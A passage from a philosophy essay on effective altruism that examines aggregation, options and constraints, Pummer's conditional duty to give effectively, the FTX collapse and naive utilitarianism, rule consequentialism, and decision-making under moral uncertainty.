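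Chappell, who gave beneficentrism its name, attacks this whole family of views in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, a post also shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chappell argues that people who refuse to aggregate don't separately want each person to do well, as someone who cared about every one of them would. The post quotes a writer called Flo, who agrees that we should help more people rather than fewer but denies that this is because value "globs together" into something bigger. The complaint is fair against Taurek, who sees no reason to prefer saving fifty people to saving one, but less fair against Voorhoeve's followers, who want to cure every headache and let headaches add up whenever nobody has much more at stake.

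Effective altruists who think that morality requires great sacrifices can't easily adopt the theory as Voorhoeve defends it. Under the Sacrifice Test, a claim is relevant only if its holder may refuse to give up what is at stake to meet a stranger's stronger claim. On Singer's stronger principle, a man should presumably give up a leg to save a stranger's life, unless a leg is of comparable moral importance. Claims to keep a leg would then be irrelevant when a life is at stake, and we should save one life rather than any number of legs. The more someone thinks we must sacrifice for strangers, the fewer claims they can add up under this test.

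## Whether wanting to do the most good implies a duty to do it

Singer's stronger principle requires people to make large sacrifices for strangers, but someone could rank outcomes just as Singer does and deny that anyone has to make those sacrifices. Suppose a donor ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, or by the prioritarian sum, and wants to bring about the best one she can. Neither ranking implies that she has a duty to do so without a further view, such as consequentialism.

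Someone who wants to do the most good can take four main positions on whether she has a duty to do it, depending on whether she believes in options, constraints, both or neither. An option would permit her to keep most of her income even if giving it away would do more good, after accounting for burnout. A constraint would forbid her to kill one person to save five, even if doing so would have the best outcome overall.

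| Her view | Must she give away most of her income? | May she kill one person to save five? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | yes | yes, and she must |
| Constraints without options | yes | no |
| Options without constraints | no | yes |
| Constraints and options | no | no |

Utilitarian and prioritarian rankings both fit every row of the table. So someone who says "I'm not a utilitarian because I would never kill or lie for the greater good" may still think she has to give away nearly everything.

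One can even hold that only outcomes matter and still deny the duty. Some utilitarians defend a scalar version of the theory, which ranks acts from better to worse without dividing them into right and wrong. Ord prefers this version to one that requires people to maximise. Under a maximising theory, someone who can save one life, 99 lives or 100 acts wrongly unless she saves 100, although the important difference is between one and 99. A scalar utilitarian holds that it would always be better if a donor gave more, but not that she has a duty to.

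### What it costs to help

Under Singer's strong principle, people may refuse only sacrifices comparable to the harm they would prevent, so how much they must give depends on what counts as comparable. On the logarithmic scale, a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone on 500 dollars a year as for someone on 50,000. Suppose sacrifices are comparable when neither is more than ten times as large as the other. The donor on 50,000 must then keep giving until a dollar does only ten times as much good for the recipient as for her, which happens when she has 5,000 dollars a year left. If only equal sacrifices are comparable, she must keep giving until she is as poor as the people she helps.

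The weak principle lets her stop as soon as she would have to give up something morally significant. Singer thought that even this would require people in rich countries to give up so much trivial spending that the consumer society might disappear. The difficulty is how to count repeated small sacrifices. One pair of muddy shoes is insignificant, but a person who has to rescue a child from a pond every day will eventually lose a great deal. Theron Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), allows that the relevant sacrifice may be the total over a whole life, so that someone who has already given up a lot may refuse to give up a little more.

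Pummer thinks that options, or permissions not to do the most good, are based on the sacrifice that doing the most good would require. A passer-by may refuse to save a drowning child if he would lose both legs, but not if he would only ruin his shoes. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan challenged defenders of options to explain why sacrifice has this effect. Most people agree that there is always some reason to bring about the better outcome. An impartial ranking of outcomes already includes the donor's sacrifice, so she needs a reason to count it again or give it extra weight.

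Scheffler, who defended options without constraints in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), held that people may give their own interests extra weight because they naturally care about their own lives regardless of how much those lives matter impartially. Kagan replied that this permits too much. If avoiding a loss of 10,000 dollars can justify letting a stranger die, it is hard to see why gaining 10,000 dollars couldn't justify killing one. Someone who believes in options can answer that there is a constraint against killing, but then they can no longer hold the position in the third row of the table. Pummer adds that Scheffler's view isn't very permissive, because it requires any sacrifice, however large, if enough good depends on it.

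Kagan's challenge doesn't show that options are incoherent, because a reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it. That is why we can admire a man who gives up his legs for a stranger without blaming one who doesn't. But a donor who relies on options has to accept this distinction as a basic feature of morality or find a deeper justification for it. Wanting to do the most good doesn't commit her either way, just as wanting to run a marathon as fast as possible doesn't create a duty to train every day.

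### Two children for the price of one

Because effective altruists object to gifts to ineffective charities, Pearlman thought they must believe in a duty to do the most good. A case in Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) helps to answer her. Two children will die unless you help. You can save one or both, but either choice requires sacrificing your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. But it seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice.

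Pummer had published a similar case the year before. One stranger is on one railway track and a hundred strangers are on another, with a runaway train heading for each. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm in front of it. You may keep your arm, but if you are going to lose it, you ought to save the hundred. Pummer bases this on the principle that, if all else is equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than another act that requires no greater sacrifice from you.

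Pummer has discussed charitable giving with at least three hundred people, and estimates that about half found it plausible that anyone who may keep a sum of money may also give it to any charity they like. Pummer thinks the example of the trains shows that this is a mistake. In a commonly cited comparison, 40,000 dollars can either train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or pay for surgery that restores the sight of 2,000 people in Africa. If the two gifts cost the donor the same, giving to the first charity wastes an opportunity to help far more people, even though she was free to give nothing.

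McMahan was uneasy about a view on which the only person who acts wrongly may be the only one who does any good. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on what else the person could have done. Saving one stranger would be heroic if nobody else could be saved, but someone who saves the one when they could save a hundred with the same sacrifice is deliberately refusing to do far more good.

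A more serious problem is what to tell someone who won't do the best thing. Suppose you dislike one of the two children and are willing to lose your arms only for the other. Horton noticed that if doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to let both die rather than save one, which can't be good advice. His solution was that once you are willing to sacrifice your arms, you can no longer use the sacrifice as an excuse, so you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought at least to save one.

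Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with this solution. First, it implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty, because being willing to make the sacrifice makes it a duty. Second, it seems to ask less of selfish people. If you are willing to lose your arms but decide to keep them, you act wrongly, while someone who was never willing to lose them does nothing wrong.

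Pummer instead rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". In a more extreme case, you can press one button to save a hundred children, or another to save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of burning coals. You may refuse to press either, and it would be wrong to choose the first when the second would hurt you no more. But it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let a hundred children die.

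On Pummer's view, you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. The same goes for charities. Suppose a donor could give the same sum to any one of three charities, and the gift would save ten lives at the first, five at the second and one at the third. She ought to give to the first or give nothing. If she has ruled out the first, she may give to the second or keep the money. She may give to the third only if she has ruled out the other two. A friend who learns that she is about to choose the third can urge her to switch without implying that she should keep the money if she won't.

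Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, call the resulting position conditional effective altruism. On this view, if people are going to give to charity, they ought to give to the one that would do the most good with the gift. Someone can accept this duty while rejecting both consequentialism and any duty to give.

The principle's reach depends on what counts as a cost. A donor whose mother went blind may find it painful to give her money to a cancer charity. If this is a substantial cost, Pummer accepts that she may choose a blindness charity that does slightly less good. But if any preference for a cause counted, nobody could criticise a rich dog lover for giving a fortune to a kennel instead of a hospital. In Pummer's variation on the train case, you lose your arm whether you save the one or the hundred, but saving the hundred also gives you a mild sore throat.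 It still seems wrong to save the one, so a small extra cost isn't enough to justify doing less good. Pummer finds stronger versions of the principle less plausible as the extra sacrifice they require grows.

The conditional duty is strongest among charities that the donor cares about equally, such as two that both prevent blindness. It gives a donor who loves opera much less reason to move money from a local opera house to aid for Bengal. To say that such a donor acts wrongly, an effective altruist must either discount her attachment to opera or claim that she had a duty to help strangers in the first place. If the movement takes a less demanding view of giving, its members can justifiably condemn fewer gifts.

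Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that the argument is "half-hearted non-consequentialism" because it assumes that people should do what is best unless the sacrifice excuses them. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist doesn't treat doing the most good as the default, so she needs no excuse for doing something else. She might say that the money is hers to use, and that an opera lover who donates to the opera is no more wasting a chance to save lives than someone who buys a piano. Pummer thinks that such property rights are limited, and that they couldn't justify saving one stranger over a hundred when saving the hundred costs no more. This reply is strong when both gifts are meant to save strangers, but weaker when the donor has another purpose, because she may reasonably deny that she was trying to do general good.

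Someone who does say she wants to do the most good can't easily use that reply. She can decide how much to give, but if she gives to a charity she knows will do much less good than another would, the choice goes against her own stated aim, whether or not it is also morally wrong.

### Constraints and their paradox

The other way to deny that we must bring about the best outcome is to accept constraints on how we may pursue it. These fit easily with wanting to do good. A lawyer can try to win every case without thinking that she may bribe a juror. Likewise, a donor can try to save as many lives as possible without thinking that she may steal the money.

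But constraints have a puzzling feature, which Nozick discussed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and Scheffler made central to his case against them. Suppose a gunman will murder five people unless you murder one. A constraint against murder forbids you to kill the one, even though doing so would mean one murder instead of five. If murder is so terrible, it seems that we should want as few murders as possible. Giving murder an enormous negative value in the ranking of outcomes doesn't explain the constraint, because five murders will still be worse than one.

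One reply is that morality gives each person a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Your aim should be that you don't murder anyone, and the gunman's should be that he doesn't. This explains the constraint, but can make it sound like a concern for one's own moral purity. Kamm appeals to the victim instead. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone would be less protected, because others could permissibly kill them whenever that would prevent enough murders. People have a higher status if nobody may use them in this way, even though more of them may be murdered as a result. A critic will ask why this status is worth having if respecting it leaves four more people dead. Kamm answers that a person's status depends on what others may permissibly do to them, not on what happens to them.

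Neither reply changes which outcome is best, so a donor who accepts a constraint still has to decide what to think when other people break it for good ends. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes "quiet" believers in constraints from "robust" ones. Both refuse to do harm themselves, but quiet believers want the best outcome, while robust ones want others to obey the constraint too. Suppose a robot will push one person in front of a trolley to save five if most people vote for it. According to the post, quiet believers shouldn't vote against pushing, since they have no reason to prevent the better outcome.

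The quiet position is uncomfortable in a movement whose members depend on one another's money. A quiet believer who ranks outcomes by total well-being would refuse to defraud anyone, but would have to hope that someone else's fraud succeeded if the proceeds would save enough lives. She would need a robust constraint, or an argument that the fraud would have a bad outcome, to object to it.

Constraints are also rarely absolute. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an 80,000 Hours article that advises against harmful work, Todd and MacAskill say that most ethicists would allow killing one person to save 100,000. Their rough impression is that many people think it permissible to do harm when the benefits are about 100 times as large. People closer to consequentialism might accept ten times, and those further from it might require more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect rather than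 a means, a benefit two to five times as large may be enough. They give the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jewish workers.

Thresholds like these create a difficulty for anyone who multiplies large benefits by small chances. Suppose killing one innocent person would lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, far above even the strictest of the three thresholds, without counting future generations. The article's figures assume the benefits are certain, and the article recommends much more caution when they aren't. But unless uncertain benefits count for less than their average, someone who thinks the survival of humanity is at stake in her work will find that her constraint almost never applies.

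### Rules kept for their effects

Two months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Karnofsky warned that a community of maximisers might come to include many dishonest people. He thought it unclear whether utilitarianism recommends keeping promises or telling the truth when a lie would bring in more donations. If 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians concluded that it does and 20 per cent that it doesn't, the 20 per cent would be enough to make the community unusually untrustworthy. Once honesty was less common, the others might also benefit less from being honest.

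A utilitarian could accept most of this warning. But Karnofsky also says that honesty is good partly because of its effects and partly in itself, and that he would be uneasy about any argument for dishonesty even if the reasoning seemed good. The claim that honesty is good in itself conflicts with utilitarianism. He rejects welfarism if he means that honesty makes an outcome better apart from anyone's well-being, and consequentialism if he means that we shouldn't lie even when the outcome would be better.

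Leading figures gave both kinds of reason after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and it emerged that customers' deposits had probably gone to rescue Bankman-Fried's trading firm. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that the movement had long stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints, and that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the end justifies the means. In early 2023, Ord told members of the movement that Bankman-Fried increasingly seemed to have been a naive utilitarian, meaning someone who makes each decision by trying to work out which option has the best consequences. Utilitarian philosophers have warned against this approach for two centuries.

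Ord is therefore defending utilitarianism against the charge that it recommended the fraud, though he said he doesn't endorse the theory. He also said that using customers' money would have been immoral even if the gamble had succeeded and the customers had been repaid. A utilitarian could accept that judgement, since a reckless gamble can be wrong even if it succeeds. Unlike a utilitarian, a believer in constraints would also condemn a theft that was certain, all things considered, to make the world better.

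Three people might refuse to take the deposits for different reasons. The first knows that people who think they have found a justified fraud are nearly always wrong, but she would take the money if she were certain it was for the best. The second thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would do the most good if everyone accepted them, and she would refuse even if she were certain. The third refuses because the money belongs to the customers. The first is a utilitarian with a good rule of thumb. *Deontology and virtue ethics as effective theories*, another post on the Forum, explains why she might want one, since it is easier to check the results of following a rule many times than to predict the results of a single act. The third clearly rejects consequentialism.

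The second, whom philosophers call a rule consequentialist, is harder to classify because she justifies every rule by its effects on well-being but sometimes condemns the act with the best outcome. Her view is therefore inconsistent with utilitarianism as defined here, and it invites the objection that she worships the rule. If the only point of a rule is to make people's lives go better, it is hard to see why she should follow it when she knows that breaking it would make them go better still.

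Alexander's post *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) is about people who fall between the first and second types. These "constraint consequentialists" try to improve the world unless doing so breaks a hard rule, such as the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Alexander gives two explanations for that rule. The first is that an assassin who expects good results is probably wrong. The second is that even the rare forecaster who is right should refrain, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refrain. A utilitarian can accept the first explanation. The second is utilitarian if the reason to refrain is that one justified killing would encourage many unjustified ones, but not if the forecaster should refrain even when nobody would ever find out.

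Alexander then looks for a formula that identifies the hard rules, but none satisfies him. Acting only on rules that everyone could follow explains the rule against assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would be better. He next tries forbidding anyone to be the first to break a working norm. This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him mislead his readers for the sake of a good charity, because bloggers already mislead people. His best attempt forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless obeying would mean cooperating while an enemy takes advantage. But he can't say how much he would have to lose by obeying before he could break the rule too.

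Alexander wrote the post because people who worry about advanced AI suspect one another of breaking such rules, some by working with the less irresponsible AI companies and others by building mass political campaigns against the technology. He tentatively concludes that neither group has done so. But he notices that one of his formulas would also excuse someone who became a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the others. The third of our three people objects more simply that guards wrong the prisoners. Alexander's difficulty suggests that ordinary constraints are hard to reconstruct from their effects alone, so a person who always follows them probably believes that something besides effects matters.

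### Acting on several theories at once

MacAskill's denial doesn't depend on choosing between these explanations, because he gives some credence to each. The article on harmful jobs gives the same reason for caution, since most professional philosophers aren't consequentialists and it would be overconfident to be certain they are wrong.

MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord developed this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). When theories can be compared on a common scale, they propose treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. We score each act by how good a choice it is according to each theory, multiply each score by our credence in that theory, and add the results. Suppose a fundraiser could save ten more lives by exaggerating a charity's success. She has 70 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 30 per cent in a theory with a constraint against lying, on which the lie is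 as bad as losing 40 lives.

| | Utilitarianism (70%) | Theory with a constraint (30%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate | 10 | −40 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should tell the truth, although she thinks utilitarianism is probably right. A convinced utilitarian with the same beliefs about the consequences would lie, so the difference is more than a change of label. If she were more than 80 per cent confident in utilitarianism, she should lie too.

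The same method can bring back the duty to give. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that she may keep 1,000 dollars and 20 per cent confident that keeping it is as wrong as leaving a child in the pond. If she gives the money away, she has done nothing wrong on either view. If she keeps it, there is a one in five chance that she has done something terrible. Unless the money matters a great deal to her, giving it away will have the better weighted score. So a person who relies on uncertainty to avoid utilitarianism's permission to lie may have to accept much of the sacrifice it requires.

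The problem becomes more serious when much more is at stake according to one theory than according to the others. Hilary Greaves and Ord showed in 2017 that, as the number of possible lives grows, this kind of weighting increasingly favours the recommendations of the total view or critical-level views, even for someone who has little credence in them. Suppose a quadrillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a foundation can either save a million people now or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million.

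| | Total view (1%) | Only people alive now count (99%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a million people now | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lower the risk of extinction | 1,000,000,000 | 8,000 | about 10,008,000 |

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the total view is false should still act as if it were true, because the second option is better as long as she gives the total view a probability above about 0.1 per cent. In choices of this kind, believing only partly in utilitarianism makes almost no difference to what she should do.

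The method doesn't even explain why MacAskill refused Cowen's bet, which had a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. If these two theories are the only ones, the bet has an average gain of 20 trillion lives on the total view and an average loss of about four billion on the other. With 1 per cent credence in the total view, the weighted gain is 200 billion lives, about 50 times the weighted loss. Explaining MacAskill's refusal requires either a theory on which extinction is vastly worse than doubling the world is good, or another way of weighing theories.

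One reply is that the table gives a saved life the same value in both columns, though nothing in the theories themselves justifies this common scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that when theories can't be compared, we should rescale them so that each theory's scores are equally spread out. If we rescale the two columns so that the gap between the options is the same size in each, the option that favors the million people wins by 99 to 1. The drawback is that a theory no longer gains influence when it implies that more is at stake in this choice. Rescaling over every choice a person might face, instead of just these two options, restores some of that influence.

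Nick Bostrom and Ord developed another approach, which is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain. Supporters of the total view would have one seat in a hundred. They couldn't direct the whole budget towards preventing extinction, but they might trade their influence over other questions for a small share of it. This approach fits MacAskill's description of acting on a compromise between moral views, and it makes his denial of utilitarianism matter in practice. The approach is also less exact, because the result depends on how the delegates bargain.

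A person could refuse to let small credences decide large questions, but one per cent isn't negligible, and any particular cut-off is hard to justify. Defenders of the simple method can point out that non-utilitarian theories benefit from the same problem. If someone gives one per cent credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, the method forbids lying to save any finite number of lives. This is stricter than most believers in constraints would want. If the person also gives some credence to a theory on which failing to save a life is infinitely wrong, the method gives no answer about whether to lie to save a life.
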